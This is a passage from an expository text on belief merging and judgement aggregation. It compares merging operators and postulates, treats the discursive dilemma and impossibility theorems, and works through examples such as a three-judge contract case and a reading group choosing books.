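No operator in the table satisfies Arb without also satisfying either Pigou–Dalton or the weaker versions of IC5 and IC6. Everaere and colleagues ask whether a full IC operator could satisfy Arb and fail Pigou–Dalton, and whether Arb singles out Gmax among distance-based operators. The sum of cubes with four atomic propositions shows that Arb does not single out Gmax if the distance is fixed in advance. The second question remains open for functions that must satisfy Arb with every distance.

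### A share in proportion to numbers

Sum can give a minority nothing, while Gmax can give even a very small minority as much as the majority. In *Proportional Belief Merging*, Haret, Lackner and colleagues (2019) look for a result between the two, in which a group's share of the outcome matches its share of the sources.

Suppose a reading group will buy exactly four books from a list of four novels and four histories. Three members want all the novels and no histories, and the fourth wants the reverse. Haret and colleagues compare sum and Gmax on this profile with *proportional approval voting*, a rule for electing committees. Each member adds 1 to a selection's score for the first book in it that they want, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and 1/4 for the fourth, and the selection with the highest total wins.

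| Novels, histories | Distance to each of the three | Distance to the fourth | Sum | Gmax list | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0 | 8 | **8** | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 6.25 |
| 3, 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | **6.5** |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | **4, 4, 4, 4** | 6 |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 6, 6, 6, 2 | 4.83 |
| 0, 4 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 2.08 |

If the fourth novel is replaced with a history, the three members lose 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total, and the other member gains 1. If a second novel is replaced, the three lose 1/3 each, or 1 in total, and the other member gains only 1/2. The rule therefore selects three novels and one history, which matches the three-to-one ratio of members.

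Extending this rule to merging violates IC2 when the number of books can vary. Suppose a single member wants one particular novel and nothing else. The rule counts only wanted books, so buying the novel alone ties with buying it together with a history, but IC2 requires the group to buy the novel alone. Haret and colleagues prove that every operator of this kind violates IC2 if it scores a state only by how many wanted items and how many items in total it contains. Exactly one version that subtracts a penalty for extra items restores IC4, but it still violates IC2. When the constraint fixes the number of items, all nine postulates hold.

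Their alternative, the *harmonic Hamming operator*, applies the same diminishing series to the number of atomic propositions on which a source agrees with the result, including those that both make false. It satisfies all nine postulates. It too is the sum operator with a different distance, which increases by larger steps as agreement decreases. For the reading group it selects three novels and one history, and for the co-owners it selects the tennis court alone or the car park alone.

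Counting agreement on rejected items changes what a fair share is. Suppose a list has six novels and two histories, and the group will buy four books. Three members want all the novels, and one wants both histories. If only wanted books count, a proportional purchase is three novels and one history. If every agreement counts, it is four novels, because the fourth member agrees with the group about the two novels it does not buy, and two agreements out of eight is that member's quarter share. Haret and colleagues prove that no operator satisfying IC1 can meet both standards. Both are weak requirements, since they apply only when each source has a complete base and the camps want entirely different things.

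### Which aim suits which purpose

If the sources are sensors or databases and the aim is to find out what is true, the number of sources supporting a claim is evidence for it. Everaere and colleagues favour majority operators in this case because of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which the majority of a larger group of independent, fairly reliable sources is more likely to be right. Gmax would ignore whether a claim had two witnesses or two hundred. Proportional results are no better suited to finding the truth. If three witnesses contradict a fourth on eight facts, there is no reason to think the fourth is right about a quarter of them.

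When the aim is to represent a group's opinions or combine its goals, the strongest argument for fairness is that people can refuse the result. An owner who loses on every point may leave, and Everaere and colleagues note that one departure can ruin the agreement. The argument weakens as the group grows. With a hundred owners in favour of building everything and owners 3 and 4 unchanged, Gmax still allows only two results, building just the tennis court or just the car park. The hundred then have more reason to leave than owner 3 had. Gmax also gives sources a reason to exaggerate, since an extreme position pulls the result towards it. Squares and the harmonic operator reduce both problems, because they protect a small minority at first but favour the majority as it grows. Proportional shares need something to divide, such as a list of books, so they do not help a group with only one yes-or-no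 question.

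## Results that no source proposed

A merged result can describe a state of the world that every source considers false. The two analysts from Delgrande and Schaub's example show how much this depends on the operator. The optimist's forecast, that all four shares will rise, has the single model 1111, and the pessimist's has 0000. There is no constraint. The states differ only in how many shares rise:

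| Shares that rise | States | Distance to optimist | Distance to pessimist | Sum | Gmax list | Gmin list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | **4** | 4, 0 | **0, 4** |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | **4** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | **4** | **2, 2** | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | **4** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | **4** | 4, 0 | **0, 4** |

Under sum, all sixteen states tie, so the group learns nothing. Gmax selects the six states in which two shares rise and two fall. Gmin, which compares distances to the closest source first, selects the two original forecasts. The drastic distance gives the same result as Gmin, since each forecast satisfies one analyst and every other state satisfies neither. Liberatore and Schaerf's arbitration, which revises each base by the other and allows either outcome, also selects the two forecasts.

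The analysts disagree about every share. Their forecasts agree only in implying that the four shares will move together, and the Gmax result contradicts this.

### Two kinds of unanimity

The nine IC postulates permit this because they protect only one kind of unanimity. In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere and colleagues distinguish two:

- **Unanimity on models (UnaM):** if a permitted state satisfies every base, it is a model of the result. This follows from IC2.
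- **Unanimity on formulas (UnaF):** if a formula follows from every base, it follows from the result, provided that at least one base is consistent with the constraint.

UnaF is equivalent to the disjunction property, which formula-based operators often have. With ∨E for the disjunction of all the bases in E:

(Disj) If ∨E is consistent with μ, then Δ_μ(E) ⊨ ∨E

UnaF and Disj are equivalent. The formula ∨E follows from every base, so UnaF requires it to follow from the result, as Disj does. Conversely, any formula that follows from every base also follows from ∨E, so by Disj it follows from the result. In terms of states, both conditions mean that the group rejects any state that all its members reject.

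Under Disj, the group can still reach new conclusions. In the bridge and school example, no source could infer that the school was shut, yet the group selected state 111, which satisfies two of the three bases. Everaere and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write, in their introduction to merging, that under Disj every consequence of the merged base already follows from some source.

They also call Disj a counterpoint to Arb, the postulate that favours middle positions. The two conflict when each source ranks some middle state above the other source's view. Arb requires the group to prefer the middle state, but Disj forbids this if neither source allows it. With Hamming distance, Gmax satisfies Arb but not Disj, and Gmin does the reverse. With the drastic distance, both operators satisfy both postulates, but only because there are no middle states.

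### When a compromise is acceptable

John wants to eat sushi and then see a film, and Mary wants to eat risotto and then go to the theatre. Sushi followed by the theatre is a reasonable compromise, but Disj would rule it out. Disj would also rule out the co-owners' reasonable compromise of building only a tennis court, which matches no owner's wishes exactly. But if two doctors prescribe different treatments, combining half of each could harm the patient.

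Konieczny and Pino Pérez say that Disj is easier to justify for beliefs than for goals. The doctors' case is not a clear example, since a treatment is a plan, just as building a tennis court is. But the parts of a building plan are useful separately, while the parts of a treatment may depend on one another. If the group knew every dangerous combination, it could exclude them all with a constraint, but Disj protects the patient even from combinations the group does not know are dangerous.

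For beliefs, the answer depends on how sources go wrong. Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, argues that not knowing how reliable the sources are does not justify assuming they are equally reliable. One alternative is to assume that one source is completely reliable but nobody knows which. This assumption made "all or none" a reasonable answer for the two analysts, and Liberatore uses it to justify arbitration. Another is to treat every assignment of reliability as possible and accept only what holds under all of them, which leads to merging by maximal consistent subsets.

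If the analysts instead make independent errors about each share, and are equally likely to be right about each, no state explains their forecasts better than any other, because in every state the two analysts together make four correct predictions and four wrong ones. A tie under Sum is therefore the correct result, and the forecasts provide no evidence for the choices Gmax and Gmin make.

### Quotas and Gmin

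A simple way to impose Disj is to add the disjunction of the bases to the constraint. With Gmax, the two analysts' result is then their two original forecasts. But if a third analyst with no opinion joins them, the disjunction allows every state, and the result under Gmax goes back to the six mixed states. Adding an analyst with no opinion has changed the result completely, which violates IC5. Everaere and colleagues show that this method can also violate IC1 and IC6.

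They propose *quota operators* instead. If the bases and the constraint are consistent, a quota operator returns their conjunction. Otherwise it keeps every permitted state that satisfies at least k bases. In their example, the constraint excludes 010 and 011, and the four bases have these models:

- K₁: 001, 010, 100, 101
- K₂: 001, 101
- K₃: 000, 011, 100
- K₄: 111

| Operator | States in the result | Postulates it can violate | Complexity of inference |
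|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of one | 000, 001, 100, 101, 111 | IC1, IC6, Maj | Three questions in NP |
| Quota of two | 001, 100, 101 | IC1, IC6, Maj | Three questions in NP |
| Quota of three | None | IC1, IC6, Maj | Three questions in NP |
| Highest quota that some state meets | 001, 100, 101 | None | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Gmin with Hamming distance | 101 | Maj | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |

Merging with a fixed quota takes little computation because there is no best score to search for, but the quota may be too high or too low. Suppose three sources believe a, not-a and b. No state satisfies all three, so a quota of three gives a contradiction, which violates IC1. A quota of one loses b, which no source disputes, because every state satisfies a or not-a and so reaches the quota. This violates IC6. Maj also fails, because repeating a base can bring more states up to the quota but never removes one that has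 already reached it.

The quota can also be a share of the sources. Maj can then fail, although Everaere and colleagues state that it holds. Suppose that one source believes a and another believes b, so merging these two gives both a and b. A third source denies a, and the quota is one half. However often the first two sources are repeated, the state in which b is true and a is false satisfies just over half of the bases, so it stays in the result.

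Raising the quota as far as possible without reaching a contradiction gives the same operator as sum with the drastic distance, which also satisfies Disj. Finding the highest quota takes more computation, but it only has to be done once for each profile and constraint.

Gmin, with any distance, supports every conclusion that the highest quota supports, and often more. In the example, 001, 100 and 101 each satisfy two bases, and Gmin chooses 101 because it is closest to the other two bases. Gmin also satisfies Disj, so it has the main advantage of the formula-based operators without their dependence on wording.

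Gmin is not always a majority operator, though the introduction by Everaere and colleagues describes it as one. Suppose ten friends want a restaurant with fish, wine and live music, and an eleventh wants one with none of these. Only two places are open, one with fish and wine but no music, and the other with none of the three. Gmin with Hamming distance selects the second because it fully satisfies the eleventh friend, and it would still do so if a thousand more friends wanted all three. Any operator that satisfies Disj must make the same choice, since nobody fully accepts the first place. Gmin does satisfy a weaker version of Maj, which applies only when the constraint is compatible with at least one base in the repeated group.

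### Results that contradict no source

Disj requires every state in the result to satisfy some source, but a source may still find its own beliefs rejected. Schwind and Marquis (2018), in *On Consensus in Belief Merging*, consider agents who accept a merged base only if it does not contradict what they already believe. This leads to a consensus postulate:

(CO) If K is in E and K ∧ μ is consistent, then K ∧ Δ_μ(E) is consistent

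In their example, three American tourists want to find the Gare St Lazare, a railway station in Paris. Alice believes it is in the north and west of the city centre. Bob believes it is in the south and more than half an hour from the airport. Charlie believes it is in the north and less than half an hour from the airport. With Hamming distance, sum gives Alice's view. This contradicts Bob's, so he will ignore the result.

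No operator can satisfy CO, IC2 and IC6 together. Suppose two sources have complete bases, X and Y, and the constraint allows only their two models. CO requires the result of merging X and Y to keep both models. IC2 requires the result of merging Y alone to be Y's model. Both results contain Y's model, so IC6 requires that merging X, Y and a second copy of Y give only that model. But X is still in the profile, so CO requires X's model to stay. CO and IC2 are also incompatible with Maj, because Maj requires the result to be Y's model alone once Y is repeated enough times.

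Schwind and Marquis keep IC2 and give up IC6. They then show that the results of consensus operators satisfying IC0 and IC8 can be very weak. If the sources compatible with the constraint conflict with one another, the merged result contains nothing beyond what every maximal consistent group of sources implies. Here, the maximal consistent groups are Alice with Charlie, and Bob alone. Bob has no view on east and west, so the merged result cannot place the station in the west, although no source disputes that it is there.

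They therefore give up IC8 as well and propose two families of operators. *Pareto operators* remove a state only if another is at least as close to every source and closer to at least one. With Hamming distance, the tourists conclude that the station is in the west, and that if it is in the south, it is more than half an hour from the airport. This contradicts nobody, and Bob and Charlie each learn something. But a Pareto operator never gives a stronger result than sum, Gmax or Gmin with the same distance, and its result can be much weaker. For the two analysts, every state that is closer to one is further from the other, so all sixteen states remain.

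The other family extends Liberatore and Schaerf's arbitration to any number of sources. It takes each source's beliefs in turn as an additional constraint, merges the other bases under it, and allows any of the outcomes. If each merge uses Gmin with Hamming distance, two possibilities remain for the tourists: north, west and less than half an hour away, or south, west and more than half an hour away. All three now learn something, but this kind of consensus doesn't make them agree, since Alice and Charlie adopt the first possibility and Bob adopts the second.

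### Combining operators to say more

Consensus operators weaken the result so that everyone can accept it. Compositional operators instead make it more informative. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Compositional Belief Merging*, use the result of one operator as the constraint for another:

(Δ² • Δ¹)_μ(E) = Δ²_{Δ¹_μ(E)}(E)

Suppose four witnesses see somebody leave the scene of a murder. One describes a young woman in a hat, another an older man in a hat, another a young man without a hat, and another an older man without a hat. The sum operator with Hamming distance gives only the conclusion that the person was a man. With the drastic distance, it allows any of the four descriptions. Applying the drastic operator to the result of the Hamming operator leaves the three descriptions of men and removes the young man in a hat, whom no witness described.

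The combined result always implies the result of the operator applied first, but the order of the operators can change the result. If one source has the model 00 and two have 11, applying sum and then Gmax gives 11, while applying Gmax and then sum gives 10 and 01. For the two analysts, sum allows all sixteen states, so the result depends only on the operator applied next.

Composition preserves every IC postulate except IC4. Suppose one source believes that a and b are both false, and another believes that exactly one is true. We merge them using sum with a distance on which b counts twice as much as a, and then using sum with a distance on which a counts twice as much as b. The first step keeps 00 and 10, and the second keeps only 00, which favours the first source. IC4 still holds if all the operators use the same distance, or if one of two operators is sum with the drastic distance. If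 we give up IC4, we can keep composing operators until only one state is left, but the last steps may rely on an arbitrary ordering of the states.

### Keeping every possible agreement

The confluence operators of Konieczny and Pino Pérez merge each option that a source leaves open separately. In their car-buying example, Mary wants a small car that is neither German nor expensive, and Peter accepts a small, expensive German car or a large car that is neither. Which compromises the pooled result contains depends on the combining function:

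| Function, with Hamming distance | Cars that one of them proposed | Cars that neither proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Gmin | All three | None |
| Gmax | Mary's car, Peter's large car | Small, expensive, not German; small, German, not expensive |
| Sum | All three | The same two |

The postulate that distinguishes confluence from merging says that a source's alternatives can always be separated in this way. With ◇ for the confluence operator:

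(UC9) ◇_μ(E ⊔ {K ∨ K′}) ≡ ◇_μ(E ⊔ {K}) ∨ ◇_μ(E ⊔ {K′})

A confluence operator can keep compromises even when the sources already agree on something. Suppose Peter would accept either the German car or exactly the car that Mary wants. By IC2, merging selects only Mary's car. Confluence with Gmax also keeps the two compromises between Mary's car and the German one, which is unnecessary if Peter is indifferent between his options. Konieczny and Pino Pérez suggest reading the result of confluence as the set of all agreements that the two could reach if they had to negotiate.

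## The discursive dilemma and the answer from merging

In the merging problems so far, each source has reported whatever it believed. A court or a hiring committee instead asks every member the same list of questions and needs an answer to each. The theory of judgement aggregation studies such groups. It grew out of a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986.

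Suppose three judges must decide a breach-of-contract case. Let p mean that the contract forbade a certain action, q that the defendant did it, and r that the defendant is liable. All three judges accept the legal rule that r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| Proposition | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: the contract forbade the action | yes | yes | no | yes |
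| q: the defendant did it | yes | no | yes | yes |
| r: the defendant is liable | yes | no | no | no |

The court can reach its verdict in two ways. Under the *premise-based* procedure, the judges vote on p and on q, and the law then determines r. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the defendant is liable. Under the *conclusion-based* procedure, the judges vote on r directly, and the defendant goes free. Kornhauser named this conflict the *doctrinal paradox* in 1992, though the Italian legal theorist Vacca had published a similar example in 1921.

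List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, argued that the problem goes beyond choosing between two procedures. Majority voting on all three propositions gives p, q and not-r, which breaks a law that every judge respected. This can happen to any group that wants to justify its decisions. In their second example, the three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three reject the sacrifice.

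Taking the questions one at a time does not help either. A political party may vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then face a vote in September on cutting everything else. The earlier decisions constrain the answer, whatever the majority now thinks. A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, and to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

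### What no voting rule can do

The general results need some definitions. The *agenda* is the fixed list of propositions on which individuals are asked to judge, together with their negations. A *judgement set* is one person's answers on the agenda. It is complete if it accepts or rejects every proposition, and consistent if the answers can all be true together. An aggregation rule takes everyone's judgement sets and returns one for the group. List and Pettit considered four conditions on such a rule:

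- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent judgement sets.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgement set is complete and consistent.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view on a proposition depends only on the individuals' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgement set.

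The first half of systematicity is *independence*, the central condition in this subject. Majority voting satisfies every condition on the list except the consistency that collective rationality requires. List and Pettit proved that every other rule also fails at least one condition if the agenda contains two atomic propositions, p and q, and any one of "p and q", "p or q" or "if p then q".

The judges' votes are enough to prove this for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether a proposition is accepted can depend only on how many people support it. In the contract case p, q and not-r have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them contradicts the law, and so does rejecting them, because that means accepting not-p, not-q and r.

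Anonymity may be too strong a requirement, since some groups have a chair or a senior expert. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, replaced it with the *unanimity principle*, by which the group accepts whatever all its members accept, and weakened systematicity to independence. They showed that even then, for a sufficiently connected agenda, the only rules that remain are dictatorships, in which the group's judgement set is always that of one fixed person.

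In a sufficiently connected agenda, a chain of implications leads from any proposition to any other, and each implication may use further propositions from the agenda as assumptions. The agenda must also connect its propositions by more than "not" and "if and only if". The court's agenda does not qualify, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as an example. There, p implies r given q, and r implies q, but no chain leads from a denial such as not-p to an affirmation such as r. A court can satisfy all the theorem's conditions without a dictator by accepting p, q or r only when all the judges do, and otherwise accepting the negation. All the judges accept r exactly when they all accept both p and q, so the result never breaks the law.

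The drawback is that one judge can block any finding. In the contract case, the court would hold that the contract did not forbid the action, that the defendant did not do it, and that the defendant is not liable, even though two of the three judges accept each premise.

This solution fails if the judges also vote on the legal doctrine. The agenda then has four propositions and is connected enough for the theorem to apply. Suppose two judges reject both p and q. One accepts the doctrine and finds no liability, while the other rejects the doctrine and finds the defendant liable on some other ground. Under the unanimity rule, the court rejects p, q, r and the doctrine. But if p, q and r are all false, the doctrine "r if and only if p and q" is true, so the court contradicts itself.

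List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reviews what a group can give up to escape these results. One option is universal domain. Majority voting is consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, because the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The three judges cannot line up in this way, because each is alone on one of the three propositions and so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

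Another option is to give up completeness. If the group accepts only propositions with more than two thirds of the votes, an agenda like the court's cannot yield a contradiction, since any three majorities of that size share a member. But in the contract case no proposition has more than two thirds, so the court finds nothing. A milder relaxation lets the group leave questions open but requires it to accept whatever follows from its other judgements. This replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, meaning that the group accepts exactly what all the members of some fixed subgroup accept.

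List thinks the most convincing escape is to give up independence. Merging does this.

### Merging the three judgements

Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, proposed treating the judges' answers as belief bases and the law as an integrity constraint. In the order p, q, r, the bases have the single models 111, 100 and 010. The constraint allows these three states and 000. With Hamming distance and sum, the relevant distances are as follows:

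| State | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Sum | Does the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** | yes |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | **4** | yes |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **4** | yes |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |

The majority's answers, 110, have the lowest total. As with the film reviews, a state's total is the number of votes against its answers, so the majority's answers always have the lowest total. Merging with sum therefore gives the same result as majority voting when the majority's answers are consistent, and otherwise selects the consistent states with the lowest total.

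Here the constraint excludes 110, and three states tie for second place. Pigozzi considers both the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedure unsatisfactory for group decisions. The first ignores the judges' views on liability, and the second ignores their views on the reasons for it, whereas merging uses all nine votes. According to Pigozzi, the paradox arises only if inconsistent judgements remain among the possible outcomes, and a constraint removes them.

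The diagnosis is incomplete, because collective rationality also excludes inconsistent outcomes, yet the impossibility theorems still hold. Merging is possible because it gives up independence. If judge 3 changes sides on both premises and now agrees with judge 2, the votes on r stay the same, one for and two against. But 100 now has a total distance of 2 and 111 still has 4, so the group rejects r, which it had left open.

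The solution's weak point is that it leaves r open. The merged base contains what the three tied states have in common, which is the law and the conclusion that p or q is true. The court knows that the contract forbade the action or that the defendant did it. It doesn't know which of these is true, or whether both are, so it can't decide whether the defendant is liable, which was the question before it. In the terms of the theorems, the merged result is consistent but incomplete.

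Combining the distances in another way does not break the tie. Each judge is at distance 2 from each of the others, so the three states have the same list of distances, and Gmax and Gmin give the same tie as sum. The drastic distance does too. Pigozzi's procedure does not select one of the tied states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group that wants a single answer must add a tie-breaking rule. Courts have such rules. For instance, if the plaintiff has to prove the case, the defendant is not held liable when the question of liability stays open. This rule comes from the law of evidence, not from merging.

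### Counting the same disagreement twice

The tie depends on treating r as an atomic proposition. Since the law defines r in terms of p and q, we can leave r out and derive the verdict from the merged result. The judges' bases then have the models 11, 10 and 01, and we need no constraint. The state 11 has a total distance of 2, 10 and 01 have 3, and 00 has 4, so the group accepts both premises and the defendant is liable.

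Giving the conclusion more weight also changes the verdict. Suppose the judges vote on a fourth proposition, that the defendant owes damages, which is true exactly when r is. Two judges now vote against liability twice, which raises its total to 6. The two states in which only one premise is true have totals of 5, so the defendant goes free, though the judges' opinions about the case have not changed. If r counts w times as much as p or q, the total is 2 + 2w for 111 and 3 + w for 100 and 010. Liability therefore wins if w is less than 1, loses if w is more than 1, and ties if w is 1, as in Pigozzi's example.

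Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object that Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice. Judges 1 and 2 both accept p. Given p, accepting r is equivalent to accepting q, so their only real disagreement is about q, but Hamming distance counts q and r separately.

Duddy and Piggins replace Hamming distance with a distance based on compromise. One judgement set lies *between* two others if it differs from both and agrees with at least one of them on every proposition. If nothing lies between two different judgement sets, the distance between them is 1. Otherwise it is the number of steps in the shortest path between them through consistent judgement sets, where each step joins two sets with nothing between them. Duddy and Piggins prove that this is the only distance that satisfies five axioms. Three are the usual conditions for a distance, including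 the triangle inequality. The fourth requires that if something lies between two judgement sets, the distance between them equals the sum of their distances to some third set. The fifth, the only one that Hamming distance violates, sets the distance at 1 when nothing lies between them.

In the contract case, no judgement set lies between 111 and 100, because any set that accepts p must either accept both q and r or reject both. The distance between them is therefore 1, as is the distance between 111 and 010. But 000 lies between 100 and 010, since all three reject r, so those two are at distance 2.

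| Permitted state | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The totals are the same as when we left r out, and the defendant is liable. Duddy and Piggins put the legal doctrine on the agenda as a fourth proposition, and liability is the only winner there too.

The choice of distance can also matter when there is no tie. In one example, two people hold 111, two hold 100 and three hold 010. With Hamming distance, 010 wins with a total of 8, while 111 and 100 each total 10 and 000 totals 11. With the new distance, 111 wins with 5, against 6 for 010. For this agenda the new distance always gives the same result as the premise-based procedure, so it resolves the doctrinal paradox in favour of the premises.

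There are two reasons to doubt that the new distance settles the matter. The first is that it also depends on the agenda. Suppose the same seven people judge p, q and "p if and only if q". The possible judgement sets are now 111, 100, 010 and 001. Any two of them agree on exactly one proposition, and neither of the other sets shares that answer, so no set lies between two others and all are at distance 1 from one another. This is the drastic distance, under which the most common judgement set wins. The group therefore follows the three people who reject p and accept q, though without the third proposition it would have accepted both. Duddy and Piggins give this example to show that their distance does not always favour the premises, but it also shows that adding a question already settled by the answers on p and q can change the outcome.

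The second reason is that a judgement on a conclusion may deserve its own weight. In the pay sacrifice example, if we count only the three conditions, the employees' bases have the models 101, 011 and 110. The state 111 is at distance 1 from each, for a total of 3, while each employee's own view has a total of 4. The group therefore accepts all three conditions and gives up the pay rise, even though every employee rejects the sacrifice. The new distance gives the same result. If Hamming distance also counts the sacrifice as a separate proposition, accepting everything has a total of 6 and each employee's own view still has 4, so the group rejects the sacrifice and leaves open which condition fails.

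The better answer depends on where the judgement on the conclusion comes from. If the employees inferred it from their views on the three conditions, their unanimity adds no evidence, because each inferred it from a doubt that the other two do not share. If they also have to live with the decision, their agreement on it matters in its own right. Neither distance distinguishes these cases, so the person who draws up the list of questions has to know which one applies.

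### The case for and against independence

Merging reaches these results by giving up independence, so it matters whether independence was worth keeping. Critics such as Chapman (2002), in *Rational Aggregation*, and Philippe Mongin object that independence makes little sense for logically connected propositions, because a view on one is a reason for or against a view on another.

Everaere and colleagues illustrate the objection with an agenda of six formulas, which we can read as a story about a warehouse. Six employees judge whether each of five deliveries arrived, and whether at least one of the five is missing. In the first case, all six agree that at least one is missing. Four of them think the first delivery arrived, and five think so of each of the other four deliveries. A majority therefore accepts all six propositions, which contradict each other. The group has to reject at least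 one, and the proposition with the least support is that the first delivery arrived, so it seems sensible to conclude that this delivery is the missing one.

In the second case, the same four employees think that all five deliveries arrived, and the other two think that none did. The majority's view is consistent, and the group should accept that everything arrived. The same people voted for and against the first delivery in both cases, so any rule that satisfies independence must give the same answer about it both times. Merging the six answers with Hamming distance and sum gives the sensible answer in each case. In the first case, rejecting the first delivery has a total distance of 8, while rejecting any other delivery has 10 and denying that anything is missing has 12.

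The example depends on the unanimous belief that something is missing having its own basis, such as a stock count that came out short. Without that basis, the first case is like that of the employees and their pay, and the better guess may be that everything arrived and each person made one mistake. But under independence, the group could not use the stock count when judging a single delivery, which is hard to defend.

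One could keep independence for atomic propositions only. The objection has less force there, since atomic propositions need not imply anything about one another. The premise-based procedure satisfies this weaker condition. But Mongin proved that for certain agendas, only dictatorships satisfy it together with universal domain, collective rationality and respect for unanimous judgements. In the example of the employees' pay, if the majority decides on each condition, the group has to accept a sacrifice that every member rejects.

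The best argument for independence concerns honesty. A rule is manipulable if someone can bring the group's view on some proposition into line with their own by misreporting their judgements. List reports a theorem he proved with Franz Dietrich, that a rule is immune to this exactly when it satisfies independence and *monotonicity*, meaning that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to drop it. The premise-based procedure is manipulable. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did the action but is not liable, and expects the court to find the defendant liable. By pretending to believe that the defendant did not do it, judge 3 turns the majority against q, and the court finds the defendant not liable.

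The same lie works under merging. If judge 3 reports 000, Hamming distance with sum selects 100, with a total of 3, instead of giving a tie, and the court finds no liability. With p and q alone, the result is 10, again no liability. The lie has a drawback that the definition of manipulation leaves out. The court now holds that the contract forbade the action and that the defendant did not do it, and judge 3 believes the opposite on both points. Whether the lie is worthwhile depends on whether judge 3 cares more about the verdict or the reasons for it.

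The protection against manipulation that independence offers is also less useful than it sounds, because the rules that provide it have other drawbacks. On an agenda connected enough for Dietrich and List's theorem, any rule that satisfies the other conditions and cannot be manipulated is a dictatorship, where only the dictator's answers count and so nobody else has a reason to lie. On the court's simpler agenda, requiring unanimity for every finding prevents manipulation, but in the contract case this rule returns 000, the permitted state with the largest total distance from the judges.

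## Judgement aggregation rules that depart least from the majority

Pigozzi's use of merging is one of many ways to give up independence. Most of the others keep the majority's answer to each question if these answers are consistent, and otherwise depart from them as little as possible. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, call a rule *majority-preserving* if it returns the majority's judgement set whenever that set is consistent. If the judges are evenly split on a proposition, the rule must return every consistent way of settling it.

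Merging with Hamming distance and sum is majority-preserving, but merging with Gmax is not. Suppose two judges accept both a and b, a third rejects both, and there is no constraint. The majority accepts both, but Gmax accepts exactly one of them, because the distances (1, 1, 1) rank ahead of (2, 0, 0). Merging with Duddy and Piggins's distance is not majority-preserving either. In an example from Lang and colleagues, eleven people judge p, q, r and whether each pair has the same truth value. Each of the six propositions is accepted by a majority, and the six are consistent together, but the rule selects the judgement set of three people who reject p.

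A group may have a reason to overrule a consistent majority, such as fairness to a minority, but consistency does not force it to.

### Five ways to measure the departure

Suppose nine judges hear the contract case, in which the defendant is liable (r) exactly when both premises (p and q) are true. Four judges accept all three propositions, three accept only p, and two accept only q. The majority accepts p by 7 votes to 2 and q by 6 to 3, but rejects r by 5 to 4, a combination the law does not allow. The table shows how far each permitted judgement set departs from the majority, with the smallest departures in bold.

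| Measure of departure | 111 | 100 | 010 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority views dropped | **1** | **1** | **1** | 2 |
| Summed Hamming distance to the judges | **10** | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Votes for the strongest view dropped | **5** | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Judges removed | **1** | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Answers changed, if every judge must stay consistent | **2** | **2** | 3 | 5 |
| Answers changed, if judges may become inconsistent | **1** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

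Counting the majority views dropped gives a three-way tie, because it treats the 7 votes for p and the 5 votes against r alike.

The summed distance takes the size of each majority into account. It counts the judges' answers that disagree with a judgement set, so the set with the smallest distance agrees with the most answers. Finding the defendant liable agrees with 17 of the 27 answers. It goes against the five-to-four majority on r, a net loss of one vote. Going against the majority on q instead would lose three votes, and going against the majority on p would lose five.

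The *ranked-agenda rule* fixes the strongest majorities first. It accepts p with 7 votes and then q with 6. The 5 votes against r come next, but rejecting r would contradict p and q, so the rule accepts r.

*Judgment aggregation rules based on minimization* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2011) introduced another rule, which removes as few judges as possible to make the majority consistent. If one of the five judges who reject r is removed, the vote on r is tied at 4 to 4. The majority still accepts p and q, which together imply r.

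The last two rows of the table come from Miller and Osherson (2009), in *Methods for distance-based judgment aggregation*, who compared four methods:

- *Prototype* selects the consistent judgement set with the smallest total distance to the judges.
- *Endpoint* selects the consistent judgement set closest to the majority's.
- *Full* changes the judges' answers as little as possible until the majority is consistent, and requires each judge's new answers to be consistent as well.
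- *Output* does the same but allows a judge's new answers to be inconsistent.

With Hamming distance, Prototype minimises the summed distance in the table, and Endpoint drops the fewest majority views.

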